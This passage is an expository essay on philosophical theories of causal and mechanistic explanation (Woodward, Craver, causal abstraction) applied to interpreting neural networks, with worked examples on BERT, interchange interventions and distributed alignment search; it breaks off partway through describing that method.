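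How robust a generalisation is under intervention does not depend on how many systems it covers. Even if only one spring in the universe obeyed Hooke's law with a particular stiffness, the law could still hold under many interventions on that spring. Likewise, a rule about one component of one network could hold under many interventions on that component.

The law is safest to use when its range is stated: stretches of up to 15 cm, at room temperature, with an undamaged spring. Woodward doesn't require the exact limits to be known. Physicists explained much with Maxwell's equations before anyone knew where the equations failed, because they only needed to know that their own cases were within the range. For an edit to a network, the range includes the kinds of input, the layers and positions, and the size of the change. The effect of Hao and Linzen's edit depended on the layer, for example,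 so an engineer who knew only that BERT has number directions could easily edit the wrong layer and conclude that the directions have no effect.

We can sometimes say that one explanation holds under a wider range of changes than another. Woodward takes an example from the economist Trygve Haavelmo, who imagined measuring how a car's top speed depends on the position of the accelerator pedal. A driver could use the results to choose a speed on a flat, dry road, but the results would no longer hold on a hill, in a headwind or after a mechanic had adjusted the engine. The principles of how the engine works hold in all these conditions, so they give a deeper explanation. Where neither range contains the other, Woodward leaves it to each science to decide which changes are important. For someone repairing a network, the important changes are presumably the repairs.

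A generalisation can pass this test without describing a system's internal workings. Siegel and Craver (2023), in *Phenomenological Laws and Mechanistic Explanations*, imagine Anna heating a balloon with a hairdryer until it pops. They accept that the ideal gas law, which relates a gas's pressure, volume and temperature, helps to explain the pop, because heating the gas is a way of changing its volume. But they deny that the law explains why gases expand when heated, since it only restates that fact mathematically. Similarly, a rule about the effect of reversing BERT's number coordinates can support that edit without explaining why those coordinates affect the verb.

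### New data, new conditions and interventions

Researchers can mean several things when they call a finding about a network robust. They may mean that it is accurate on new data from the same source, as when a probe trained on some newspaper sentences also works on others. They may mean that it is stable when background conditions change, as when the probe still works on legal documents or after engineers train the network further. Or they may mean that it is invariant under interventions, so that it still holds when someone changes the variables it describes.

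Accuracy on new data can't take the place of an intervention, however much data there is. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains why with equations like these:

- Y = 2X + U
- Z = X + 3Y + V

We can read X, Y and Z as three activations in a network, and U and V as whatever else affects Y and Z. Substituting the first equation into the second gives Z = 7X + W, where W = 3U + V. If we keep the first equation and replace the second with this one, the new pair fits every normal run of the network exactly as well as the original. But if someone raised Y by 1 and left X alone, Z would rise by 3 in the original version and stay the same in the new one, because Y no longer appears in the equation for Z.

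Stability under background changes is different from invariance under intervention. Woodward points out that every generalisation is stable under some background changes, even if it is true only by accident. The coins in Clinton's pocket would still have been dimes if Mars had been in a different position, but that generalisation is not invariant under intervention. By contrast, the pedal rule holds when a driver intervenes on one of its variables by pressing the pedal to different depths on a flat road, but it fails when the background changes and the road starts to climb.

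From the mid-nineteenth to the mid-twentieth century, unemployment in many Western countries tended to be low when inflation was high, a pattern economists call the Phillips curve. Some economic models implied that a government could therefore reduce unemployment by raising inflation. As Woodward recounts, the economist Robert Lucas objected that workers and employers would come to expect the higher prices, and that unemployment would then return to its earlier level. If Lucas was right, a correlation that had held for a century did not show what would happen if a government raised inflation.

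The effect of an intervention still has to be tested under new conditions. A successful edit to a direction on newspaper sentences is evidence that the direction affects the output for sentences of that kind. Someone would have to repeat the edit on legal documents to find out whether the effect extends to them.

### Objections

A common complaint is that the account is circular. An intervention must *cause* X to change and must not *affect* Y by other routes, so the definition relies on the notion of causation it is supposed to clarify. Woodward agrees that the account doesn't reduce causation to anything else, but denies that the circularity is vicious. To check the conditions, an experimenter has to know how the intervention affects X and what else affects Y, but not whether X affects Y. If that knowledge were necessary, nobody could learn about causes from experiments. The reply is especially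 strong for networks, because researchers know from a network's design which activations feed into which.

The account is also substantive, because it differs from other theories about what counts as a cause. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it implies that a gardener's failure to water a plant can cause the plant's death, since watering would have saved it. Theories that require a cause to transfer something like energy to its effect imply that the failure can't cause the death. The account likewise implies that a unit with zero activation can be a cause of a network's answer, if a different activation would have changed the answer.

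A second group of objections concerns interventions that nobody could carry out. The moon's gravity causes the tides, but we can't move the moon. The statistician Paul Holland, known for the slogan "no causation without manipulation", had a deeper worry about supposed causes such as race or species, where it is unclear what a change would be. Nobody knows, for example, what it would mean to turn a particular raven into a lizard. Woodward's answer is to count an intervention as possible if we have a well-grounded theory for working out its results. We can use Newton's theory of gravity to work out how moving the moon would affect the tides. We have no such theory for turning ravens into lizards, so it would be clearer to replace "being a raven makes a bird black" with a claim about the genes and chemical pathways that produce the pigment.

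Critics have attacked this notion of possibility. *A Theory of Causation in the Social and Biological Sciences* argues that possible interventions are either dispensable or lead to the wrong verdicts about counterfactuals. *Some Explanatory Issues with Woodward's Notion of Intervention* (2023) similarly argues that, in some explanations, the notion is impossible to define or can be replaced by other kinds of manipulation. These criticisms matter little for neural networks, because researchers can actually carry out their interventions on activations and so have little need for a theory of which ones are possible.

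Vagueness is a more serious problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also discusses causal claims that are unclear because changing the supposed cause in different ways gives different results. The claim about what BERT would have written "had the subject been plural" is unclear in this way.

Even a well-defined intervention may be what philosophers call *fat-handed*, meaning that it changes several causes of an outcome at once. For example, if we moved the moon by moving another massive body, that body might also affect the tides directly. This would violate the condition that an intervention must affect the outcome only through the variable it targets. Woodward argues that we can still use Newton's theory to calculate the effect of moving the moon alone.

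An edit to a network can change activations by exactly the intended amount and still be fat-handed, meaning that it changes features other than its target. Suppose two features correspond to unit vectors with a cosine similarity of 0.6. Moving an activation 10 units along the first vector also raises its coordinate along the second by 6. The researcher can avoid this by using only the part of the first vector that is perpendicular to the second, but that requires knowing about the second feature. A fat-handed edit can still be useful if it works reliably, because we can predict that it will work again on similar inputs, even though we can't tell which feature was responsible.

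The last objection is that it may not be possible to change a system's parts separately. Woodward expects each equation in a causal model to describe a distinct mechanism that someone could change without changing the others. In the first pair of equations above, cutting the connection from Y to Z changes only the 3, which becomes 0. In the second pair, the same cut changes the 7 to 1, because the 7 combines several connections (1 + 2 × 3), whereas each number in the original equations describes just one. Philosophers call this kind of separability *modularity*, and Cartwright claimed in the title of a 2001 paper that it "can—and generally does—fail". Woodward doesn't insist that every real system is modular. He grants, for instance, that the effects of water and fertiliser on a plant may not be separable.

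An engineer can change any one of a network's weights without changing the rest, but the larger parts that appear in explanations may not be separately changeable. If the same weights help compute both the carry and the ones digit when a network adds two numbers, any change to those weights that alters one computation may also alter the other. An explanation that treats the two computations as separate mechanisms may then be accurate about edits to activations but wrong about edits to weights.

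One part can also mask another's effect. In the device that computes its ones by subtraction, the carry affects the answer, but forcing it to 0 leaves the answer unchanged because the ones change to compensate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes a variable's total effect from its effect along a particular route, which an experimenter can measure by holding other variables fixed. For 27 + 64, holding the ones at 1 and forcing the carry to 0 changes the answer from 91 to 81. Similarly, when geneticists suspect that a second gene takes over whenever they switch off the first, they keep the second inactive and then vary the first.

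## The tie to real structure inside the system

A system's inputs are usually the easiest part to change, and a rule can predict the effects of changing them without describing anything inside the system. The rule "the display shows the sum of the two numbers" is true of both the carry adder and the look-up adder. Typing 28 instead of 27 is an intervention, and the rule correctly predicts that the answer will go from 91 to 92. By Woodward's standard, the rule therefore explains something about both devices. But it can't predict what either device will display after someone cuts a wire inside it.

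For this reason, some philosophers want an explanation to describe the *mechanism* behind a behaviour, meaning the parts that produce it through their activities and interactions. In *The Explanatory Force of Dynamical and Mathematical Models in Neuroscience*, Kaplan and Craver (2011) argued that a mathematical model explains a phenomenon, rather than redescribing it, only if it plausibly maps onto the mechanism. *Explanatory models in neuroscience* (2021) describes this as requiring the model's variables to correspond to identifiable components, activities or organisational features of the mechanism, and the dependencies between the variables to correspond to causal relations in the mechanism.

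In the carry adder, the variable c might correspond to a switch that is on whenever the carry is 1. The "+ c" in the equation t = a₁ + b₁ + c would then correspond to a wire from that switch to the part that adds the tens. If we applied the same model to the look-up adder, the lamp could stand in for c, since it lights whenever the carry is 1, but nothing in the device corresponds to the "+ c".

Siegel and Craver point out that a model needs to include only some of the mechanism's details to meet this requirement, and that adding more doesn't automatically make it a better explanation.

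### Models that only fit the phenomenon

In *When mechanistic models explain*, Craver calls a model *phenomenal* if it reproduces a system's behaviour without revealing anything about the mechanism. Ptolemy's astronomy is a classic case. It places each planet on a small circle, or epicycle, whose centre travels around a larger circle. The model predicts where the planets will appear in the sky, but nobody now thinks these circles explain why the planets move.

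Balmer's formula for the light that hydrogen gives off is another case. In ångströms (ten-billionths of a metre), the wavelengths are

λ = 3645.6 × n² / (n² − 4).

Setting n to 3 gives 6,562, a red line in the spectrum, and setting it to 4 gives 4,861, a blue-green one. Craver objects that the formula contains no independent variable that anyone could manipulate. That was a fair description in 1885, when n was just a whole number that made the formula work. In 1913 Niels Bohr proposed that n numbers the energy level from which an electron drops to the second level. Physicists could then use the same formula to predict which line would appear if they raised electrons to a particular level.

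Craver's main example is a far more successful model. In 1952 Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley published equations for the action potential, the electrical pulse that travels along a nerve cell. During the pulse, sodium and potassium ions cross the cell's membrane, and the voltage across it rises from about −65 to +35 millivolts and falls back again. The total current is

I = C dV/dt + G_K n⁴(V − V_K) + G_Na m³h(V − V_Na) + G_l(V − V_l).

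The first term is the current that charges the membrane. The others are the potassium current, the sodium current and a small leak current from other ions. Each G is a maximum conductance, and n, m and h are numbers between 0 and 1 that vary with voltage and time. If m is 0.5 and h is 0.6, m³h is 0.075, so the sodium conductance is 7.5% of its maximum.

Hodgkin and Huxley had a possible mechanism in mind, in which sodium could pass when three particles had moved into place and a fourth was not blocking the way. If each of the three is in place with probability m, and the blocker is absent with probability h, m³h is the probability that sodium can pass. But they chose this expression because it fitted their measurements, and they warned that "the success of the equations is no evidence in favour of the mechanism". Craver quotes the neuroscientist Michael Mauk's remark that they could have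 put the conductances in look-up tables.

The equations still support some interventions. Neuroscientists can use them to predict the current when they hold the voltage at a chosen value, or set G_Na to 0 to represent the effect of tetrodotoxin, a poison that stops sodium from crossing the membrane. This works because the sodium current is a real and separate part of the process. But nobody in 1952 could have relied on m and h to predict the effect of altering one of the particles. Later researchers isolated the protein channels that the ions pass through, and found that a ball on a chain of protein plugs the sodium channel. Cutting the chain keeps the channel from closing in this way. Craver grants that the equations turned out to match some features of the channels, but considers the match imperfect and lucky.

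Some terms in a model can therefore correspond to parts of the mechanism while others do not, and the model supports interventions on the system's internals only where the correspondence holds. Craver defends the mapping requirement on practical grounds, arguing that if we know the mechanism behind a regularity, we can work out when the regularity would change or fail.

An explanation has to describe the mechanism the system actually uses, not just one that would produce the same behaviour. Two sticks with logarithmic scales can be used to multiply, but most people don't multiply that way. Craver calls a description of a mechanism that could produce the behaviour a *how-possibly* model, and a description of the one that does a *how-actually* model. He also warns that words like "encode", "process" and "represent" can make a gap in understanding look like a finding. For example, a diagram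 of a language model might have an arrow from a box marked "encodes the subject" to a box marked "selects the verb". Unless researchers can find parts of the network that match the boxes and a connection that matches the arrow, the diagram adds nothing to the observation that the model gets its verbs right.

### Which parts belong to the mechanism

Most systems contain parts that play no role in a given behaviour. A part is *constitutively relevant* to a behaviour if its activity helps make up that behaviour. Craver proposed identifying such parts by *mutual manipulability*, which means that some intervention on the part changes the system's behaviour and some intervention on that behaviour changes the part.

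The leaves of the mimosa plant, for example, fold when touched because certain cells release potassium, lose pressure and collapse. Drugs that block the potassium channels interfere with the folding, and touching the plant makes the cells release potassium, so potassium release passes the test in both directions.

The adders show why the test needs both directions. Typing a new sum can change the look-up adder's lamp, but removing the lamp doesn't change any answer. Cutting the power cable stops the answers, but typing a new sum doesn't affect the cable if the device draws the same current for every sum. Only the carry in the carry adder passes both halves of the test.

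Baumgartner and Gebharter object in *Constitutive relevance, mutual manipulability, and fat-handedness* that the second half of the test makes no sense under Woodward's definition of an intervention. To test whether the folding affects the cells, an experimenter would have to change the folding in a way that affected the cells only through the folding. But the folding consists of what the plant's parts do, so whatever changes it must also change some of those parts directly. If no proper intervention on the folding exists, mutual manipulability implies that no part is ever constitutively relevant. The alternative is to accept that the folding causes what happens in the cells. Most mechanists reject this because causes come before their effects and are distinct from them, whereas a whole overlaps with its parts and changes at the same time as they do.

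Baumgartner and Gebharter solve the problem by treating it as evidence. If experimenters find mutual manipulability, and their interventions on the whole are also fat-handed, the best explanation is that the part helps to make up the whole. *Why there isn’t inter-level causation in mechanisms* also uses fat-handed interventions to explain how parts and wholes can vary together without either causing the other.

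Craver, Glennan and Povich, in *Constitutive Relevance & Mutual Manipulability Revisited*, reply that experimenters don't intervene on the whole. When they tap a roundworm on the head to see which neurons fire as it backs away, they intervene on the event that starts the process. The tap comes before the firing and is distinct from it, so it can be an ordinary cause. On this view, a neuron is constitutively relevant if its firing lies causally between the tap and the backward movement. Craver and colleagues offer a revised test, *matched interlevel experiments*, as sufficient evidence of relevance rather than a definition of it. The dispute continues, and Baumgartner and Casini, in *Constitution, Non-Causal Explanation, and Demarcation*, acknowledge that the revised theory is gaining support in various fields.

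The reply seems good enough for neural networks, because a researcher can change what the network does by giving it a different input, which is distinct from every later activation. But causal betweenness is too easy to satisfy on its own, since nearly every unit in a standard network lies on some path from input to output. Researchers also need to know what difference the unit makes. An interchange intervention tests both the input's effect on the unit and the unit's effect on the output, by copying the activation produced by one input into a run on another.

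### Explanations without mechanisms

Woodward and Michael Rescorla object that the mapping requirement rules out good explanations. Rescorla's example is Bayesian models of perception, which describe how a person's perception depends on the light reaching the eye and on prior expectations. These models predict what the person would have seen in different light or after different experiences, but they don't include neurons.

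Siegel and Craver answer as they do for the gas law and Anna's balloon. They say a Bayesian model is enough to explain why John sees a green circle, but not why his visual system roughly follows Bayes' rule. Philosophers call explanations by earlier causes *etiological* and explanations by parts *constitutive*, and the mapping requirement applies only to constitutive ones. This distinction removes much of the disagreement. Woodward holds that an abstract model of memory explains only if it captures dependencies in real neural structures, and Siegel and Craver would accept such a model as a constitutive explanation, though perhaps an incomplete one.

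Other critics reject the requirement even for some explanations of how the brain works. Ross (2014), in *Dynamical Models and Explanation in Neuroscience*, argues that the requirement can't accommodate minimal models, which explain why physically different systems behave alike by showing that their differences don't matter to the behaviour. *Minimal models and canonical neural computations* (2014) presents similar difficulties from computational neuroscience. The philosopher Frances Egan argues that naming the mathematical function a system computes can explain an ability, even if nobody knows how the system computes it. For instance, a shop till gives correct totals because it adds, whether it carries digits or looks up sums in a table.

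Replacing one kind of till with the other would leave the totals the same. These explanations support that intervention, which a description of the carry might obscure. But these explanations don't help predict the effect of forcing the carry to 0, so a critic who is right about explanation could still be wrong to rely on such an account when repairing a till.

Daniel Dennett's "Real Patterns" (1991) suggests a more permissive view of what is real. His example is the Game of Life, in which a simple rule switches the cells of a grid on and off. One shape of five live cells, the glider, reappears one cell further along a diagonal every four steps. For Dennett, a pattern is real if it allows a more efficient description of the data than a list of every cell, and describing the grid in terms of gliders takes far less work. No cell belongs to a glider for long, but a player can still delete the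 glider by switching off its five live cells, and can predict that it will then never reach the shape in its path.

So a real part can be made of different pieces at different times. But an efficient description doesn't guarantee that the system contains a matching part to change. The rules of addition describe the look-up adder's 8,100 answers far more briefly than the table does, but the device has no carry to change.

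Richmond, in *How Computation Explains*, argues that computational explanations of the brain don't need a theory of what makes a physical system a computer. Many philosophers think they do, but such theories have trouble ruling out that a rock computes sums, if we can choose freely enough which of its states stand for which numbers. Engineers apply fluid dynamics to traffic jams without believing that traffic is a fluid, and Richmond thinks neuroscientists can likewise use the language of computing to describe causal structure in the brain. This seems right, but it doesn't make phenomenal models explanatory, because Richmond still wants computational explanations to describe the processes that generate behaviour.

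### Mechanisms in neural networks

*Explaining AI through mechanistic interpretability* (Kästner and Crook, 2024) argues that researchers should study complex networks as biologists study organisms, by working out which components perform which functions. Engineers choose a network's layers and connections, but training determines how the network uses them.

Kästner and Crook use the example of CLIP, a model that matches images with text. When researchers stuck a label reading "phone" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as a phone. A method that highlights influential parts of the image would point to the label, but wouldn't explain why CLIP relied on it. Researchers then found neurons in CLIP that respond both to images and to written words. According to Kästner and Crook, this made the mistake easy to explain and predict. The finding suggests which other labels would fool CLIP. But these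 neurons could be like the look-up adder's lamp, so researchers would also have to change them to show that they cause the mistake.

*A Mechanistic Explanatory Strategy for XAI* (Rabiza, 2024) describes the method in three steps. Researchers break the system into parts and operations (decomposition), work out which part performs which operation (localisation), and may then build a model from what they have learned (recomposition). Rabiza's examples of parts include neurons, layers, circuits and patterns of activation.

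It is less clear in what sense these parts are real. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability*, require explanations to be *ontic*, meaning that they consist of real, physical entities. They compare features to subatomic particles, which physicists had to posit before they could find them. Yet they also describe networks as abstract mathematical objects rather than physical ones. Rabiza deals with this by assuming that neurons are abstractions of hardware components. But a computer can store the same activation at a different memory address on every run, and setting that activation to 0 has the same effect wherever it is stored. The activation matters for predicting interventions because later computations depend on it.

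Ayonrinde and Jaburi also distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* to the extent that the activations it implies at each layer match the network's. The second standard rules out many how-possibly models. But two explanations can imply the same activations in normal runs and still predict different results after an edit. Elsewhere, they ask that an explanation's causal structure match the network's, and interventions depend on this stronger condition.

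*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* challenges the idea that a network has one true decomposition. Biologists find mechanisms in organs, cells and molecules, and none of these levels is the only real one. The paper recommends judging a decomposition by how well it supports understanding, prediction and intervention, rather than by how well it mirrors the "real" structure. This standard is compatible with the mapping requirement, because several descriptions can map onto the same system at different levels. For example, an engineer can describe the carry adder by its columns or by its transistors. But if one description implies that forcing the carry to 0 gives 81 and another implies 91, at most one is right.

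### Directions as parts

Single neurons would be the most convenient parts, but features are often directions in activation space instead. One hypothesis is that networks store features along almost perpendicular directions, which lets them represent more features than they have neurons. Mechanistic philosophers have no reason to object to parts spread over many neurons. Zednik (2011) argues in *The Nature of Dynamical Explanation* that some explanations in cognitive science already describe mechanisms far more complex and distributed than those philosophers typically consider.

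A researcher can measure and edit activations along any of infinitely many directions in activation space, but these directions can't all be parts in an informative sense. Suppose two neurons have activations a₁ = 3 and a₂ = 1, and the only later unit that reads them computes 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂, which is 2.6. If someone raises a₁ by 0.8 and lowers a₂ by 0.6, the unit still computes 2.6. The rest of the network is therefore affected by changes along the direction (0.6, 0.8) but not by changes perpendicular to it.

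Editing a₁ alone would also change the unit, so that edit can't show whether the part that matters is the first neuron or the combination 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂. To tell them apart, the researcher also has to make edits that leave each proposed part unchanged. Changing a₂ while holding a₁ fixed affects the unit, so the unit doesn't depend on the first neuron alone, but no edit that leaves 0.6a₁ + 0.8a₂ unchanged has any effect. In a real network, thousands of later units may read the same activations along different directions, so a direction can be a real part for one behaviour and irrelevant to another.

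By Craver's criteria, a real part has a stable set of properties, and independent methods can detect it. Scientists can use it to change other things. It is relevant to the behaviour and exists under the conditions that the explanation is about, not only in contrived experiments. Reversing Hao and Linzen's number directions in BERT made most verbs wrong, which is good evidence that the directions are relevant and can be used to change other things. There is weaker evidence that they meet the criterion about ordinary conditions, because BERT may rarely produce values as large as the edited ones by itself. Finding the same directions with a method that doesn't rely on probes would strengthen the case that they are real parts.

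Even if the directions are real, the label "number" could be wrong. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* distinguishes a representation's *vehicle*, the part of the network that carries information, from its *content*, what the information is about. BERT's directions might carry the number of the subject or the form that the verb should take. The two nearly always agree, but they differ when someone writes "you are" to one person, because the verb has the same form as it would with a plural subject. An engineer who had the right directions but the wrong content would correctly predict the effect of an edit on most sentences, but not on sentences like this one.

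## Causal abstraction: testing a high-level account against a network

The mapping that Kaplan and Craver require is hard to check in a network with thousands of units, where the parts may be directions in activation space. Researchers have borrowed a test from the theory of causal models. They write the proposed account as a small causal model, make matching changes to the account and the network, and compare the results. If the results always match, the account is a *causal abstraction* of the network.

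### The condition

Let L (for low-level) be the causal model of the detailed system and H (for high-level) the simpler account. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, state the condition as

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i)).

Here i is an intervention on the detailed system L, and L_i is L with that intervention applied. Run computes the values of all the variables. The function τ translates a state of L into a state of the simpler model H, and ω translates an intervention on L into an intervention on H. Both functions may be partial, so some states and interventions of L may have no counterpart in H. The equation must hold for every intervention that ω translates. In words, changing L and then translating the outcome must give the same result as translating the change and then making it in H.

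Suppose the carry adder stores its carry as a voltage on a wire, with 5 volts for 1 and 0 volts for 0. We hold the wire at 0 volts while the device adds 27 and 64. For the left side of the equation, we measure the device's voltages and translate them, which gives a carry of 0, a ones digit of 1, a tens digit of 8 and an answer of 81. For the right side, we apply do(c = 0) to the adder's equations and get the same four values. The device that computes its ones digit by subtraction fails this test because its answer stays at 91.

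Typing in a sum also counts as an intervention, so even a purely behavioural account such as "the display shows the sum" can be a causal abstraction. *Causal Abstraction* (Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues, 2025) treats such accounts as causal models with only two variables, an input and an output. An engineer therefore learns little from hearing that an account is a causal abstraction without also knowing which interventions ω translates.

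Rubenstein and colleagues introduced this condition in 2017 as *exact transformation*. Their models involved chance, so they compared the probabilities of outcomes, not single outcomes. Saulus, Lacoste-Julien and Sridhar (2026) explain in *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* that Beckers and Halpern found this too weak in 2019 because an unfortunate choice of probabilities can hide a difference in mechanism. For example, suppose a lamp lights when exactly one of two switches is up, and a coin toss sets the second switch. The lamp then lights half the time however the first switch is set, so a model in which the first switch does nothing gets every probability right.

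Beckers and Halpern therefore required a match for every probability distribution over the detailed system's background conditions. If the second switch always stays down, the lamp follows the first switch, and no choice of probabilities can make the false model pass.

A network's computation is deterministic, so Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues compare individual runs instead. They also allow interventions that modify a variable's function rather than replace it, for example by setting one digit of a number to 7 and keeping the others. Analysing networks requires such interventions because an edit along a direction changes only part of each unit's contribution. With this extension, Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe many existing methods, including ablation, activation patching and causal scrubbing, as special cases of causal abstraction.

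### A network built to match an algorithm

*Constructive abstraction*, which Beckers and Halpern also introduced, is a stricter relation. Each variable of H must get its value only from its own group of variables in L. The groups can't overlap, though some variables of L may belong to none of them. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that every such mapping amounts to three steps: ignore some variables, merge the others into groups, and merge values that H doesn't distinguish.

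Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate this with a small network whose weights they chose by hand. It receives four numbers, each 0 or 1, and decides whether the first two are related in the same way as the last two. The answer is "yes" for (1, 1, 0, 0), because the numbers match in both pairs, and for (1, 0, 0, 1), because they differ in both pairs. It is "no" for (1, 1, 1, 0), because they match only in the first pair. Psychologists use a picture version of this task to study whether children and animals can recognise a relation between relations.

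An obvious algorithm for the task has two intermediate variables.

- B₁ = 1 if x₁ = x₂, otherwise 0
- B₂ = 1 if x₃ = x₄, otherwise 0
- answer: "yes" if B₁ = B₂, otherwise "no"

The network computes equality using only addition, multiplication by fixed weights, and the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which turns negative numbers into 0. Its first hidden layer has four units.

- h₁ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) and h₂ = ReLU(x₂ − x₁)
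- h₃ = ReLU(x₃ − x₄) and h₄ = ReLU(x₄ − x₃)

At most one unit in each pair is above 0, so h₁ + h₂ equals |x₁ − x₂|, which we can call a, and h₃ + h₄ equals |x₃ − x₄|, which we can call b. The four units of the second hidden layer compute ReLU(a − b), ReLU(b − a), a and b. The output unit reads them with the weights 1, 1, −0.99 and −0.99, which gives

y = ReLU(|a − b| − 0.99(a + b)).

An output of 0 means "yes" and anything above 0 means "no". Since a and b are each 0 or 1 on every input, there are only four cases.

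| First pair | Second pair | a | b | Before the last ReLU | y | Answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| equal | equal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | unequal | 1 | 1 | −1.98 | 0 | yes |
| unequal | equal | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |
| equal | unequal | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0.01 | no |

(The weights can't be exactly −1, because the last two rows would then also come to 0 and the network would always answer "yes".)

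The alignment map assigns h₁ and h₂ to B₁, and h₃ and h₄ to B₂. It maps each pair of units to 1 if their activations are equal and to 0 otherwise, and it doesn't use the second hidden layer. On real inputs, h₁ and h₂ take only the values (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). The algorithm doesn't depend on which of two unequal numbers is larger, so the map sends both (1, 0) and (0, 1) to 0.

An interchange intervention tests this map. On the base input (1, 1, 1, 0), a is 0 and b is 1, so y is 0.01 and the network answers "no". We then take an input that begins with (1, 0), for which h₁ is 1 and h₂ is 0, and copy those two activations into the run on the base input. Now a and b are both 1, so the sum before the last ReLU is −1.98 and the answer becomes "yes". The algorithm predicts this, because the copied B₁ is 0 and B₂ was already 0.

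Running the other interchange interventions is unnecessary because each leaves a and b at 0 or 1. The table already contains their results, and the algorithm is right in all four rows.

The account can still fail for activations that no input produces. Suppose someone sets both h₁ and h₂ to 5 while x₃ and x₄ are equal. Because the two units are equal, the map assigns them the value "same", and the algorithm predicts "yes". But the second hidden layer receives h₁ + h₂ = 10 in place of a, and b is 0, so the output is 10 − 9.9 = 0.1, which means "no".

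Geiger, Harding and Icard avoid this by restricting interventions to values that occur in the network across its inputs. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues do the same when they construct alignment maps for interchange interventions, leaving the map undefined for every other value. This definition is reasonable, but it means the account does not support setting the units to 5.

For this network, we can calculate the range of activations over which a better account would hold. Suppose a new map classifies the first pair as "same" only if h₁ and h₂ are both 0. It agrees with the original map on every value that an input can produce, so no interchange intervention could distinguish the two. But the new map classifies (5, 5) as "different", which correctly predicts "no". If b is still 0 or 1 and neither unit is negative, the new account holds whenever h₁ + h₂ is exactly 0 or lies between about 0.005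 and 199. Above 199, an unequal second pair gives "no" where the algorithm predicts "yes". This is a range of invariance in Woodward's sense, and we can state it precisely only because the network has few weights and we know them all.

### Changing the coordinates

Training rarely produces such tidy groups of units. Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, show the difficulty with a network that should output "true" only when both of its inputs are 1. With rounded weights, its two hidden units are

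- h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂
- h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂

and it outputs "true" if h₁ + h₂ is above 1.8. For (1, 1) the sum is 1.88, and for every other input it is at most 1.28, so the network is always right.

The proposed algorithm keeps each input in its own variable and then checks whether both are 1. It seems natural to match the first variable with h₁. If we copy that variable from a run on (1, 1) into a run on (0, 1), the algorithm predicts "true". But copying h₁ gives 0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54, which is below 1.8, so the network outputs "false". It would be wrong to conclude that the network doesn't keep the inputs separate. Each unit holds a mixture of the two, and we can undo the mixing with new coordinates:

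- y₁ = 0.94h₁ + 0.34h₂
- y₂ = −0.34h₁ + 0.94h₂

Up to rounding, y₁ equals x₁ and y₂ equals x₂. The change of coordinates rotates the axes by 20 degrees. Copying y₁ from the run on (1, 1) into the run on (0, 1) gives (1, 1) in the new coordinates, which is h₁ = 0.60 and h₂ = 1.28 in the original ones. The sum is 1.88 and the output is "true", as the algorithm predicts.

Geiger, Harding and Icard call H an *abstraction-under-translation* of L if we can describe L's states in new coordinates, without losing information, so that H is a constructive abstraction of the result. They consider this relation necessary for a system to implement an algorithm. They don't claim it is sufficient, because unrestricted changes of coordinates would let nearly any network count as implementing nearly any algorithm.

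Some changes of coordinates destroy a constructive abstraction even though they lose no information. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (Zaghw, Brendel and Reizinger, 2026) gives an example with two variables, X₁ and X₂, each 0 or 1. The new coordinates are Y₁, which is 1 if X₁ and X₂ differ and 0 otherwise, and Y₂, which equals X₂. Setting X₁ to 0 now requires setting Y₁ to the value of Y₂ instead of to a constant. X₁ also depends on both new coordinates, so it no longer has its own group of coordinates.

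Zaghw and colleagues prove that a change is safe for every constructive abstraction with the same groups exactly when it consists of a reversible change within a group, followed by a reordering of the coordinates. For example, if a concept occupies a plane in activation space, researchers can choose any two axes within the plane, as long as their edits replace both coordinates together.

### Interchange intervention accuracy

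Large networks almost never satisfy the condition perfectly, so researchers measure how often it holds. *Interchange intervention accuracy* (IIA) is the share of interchange interventions after which the network gives the answer that the algorithm predicts. For n pairs of a base input b and a source input s,

IIA = (1/n) Σ [N(b, s) = A(b, s)],

where N(b, s) is the network's answer on b after receiving part of its state from s, A(b, s) is the algorithm's answer after the matching swap, and the bracket is 1 if they agree and 0 otherwise. If b and s are always the same input, nothing changes in the swap and IIA is just ordinary accuracy.

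In the hand-built equality network, the correct alignment map has an IIA of 100%. If we match B₁ with h₁ alone, the IIA over all pairs of inputs is 11/16, or about 69%. This is only about 19 points above the score of a unit connected to nothing. Such a unit would score 50%, because swapping it never changes the network's answer, and the algorithm predicts no change whenever the base and the source have the same relation in their first pair, which is half the time.

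The baseline therefore depends on which inputs the researcher chooses. If the base and the source shared that relation in 90% of the pairs, the disconnected unit would score 90%. An IIA is hard to interpret unless the reader knows how often the algorithm predicts a change.

A network is less likely to match a high-level account by chance when the task has many possible answers. The Stanford AI Lab describes a network that adds three numbers and might do so by first adding two of them. If it does, the partial sum is 4 for the inputs 1, 3 and 5, and 9 for the inputs 4, 5 and 6. Copying the 9 into the first run should then change the answer from 9 to 14. An answer of exactly 14 would be better evidence for the account than a switch from "no" to "yes" in a task with only those two answers.

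An average also doesn't show where the account fails. An IIA of 95% could mean that the account fails on a random 5% of swaps, or that it always fails on one kind of input, which makes up 5% of the sample. In the second case, an engineer could avoid using the account on that kind of input, but only after identifying it. Beckers and colleagues have proposed measuring the largest mismatch instead of the average, which is safer but would rule out most accounts of real networks.

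### Distributed alignment search

Geiger, Wu and colleagues introduced *distributed alignment search* (DAS), which learns by trial and error how to rotate a trained network's activations, so researchers do not have to specify the rotation themselves.

1. The researcher writes down an algorithm, picks a layer of the network, and decides how many dimensions each of the algorithm's variables may occupy.
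2. The researcher picks a base input, a source input and a variable to swap, and works out the algorithm's answer after the swap.
3. A computer runs the network on both inputs and rotates the two activations with a matrix R, which is arbitrary at first.
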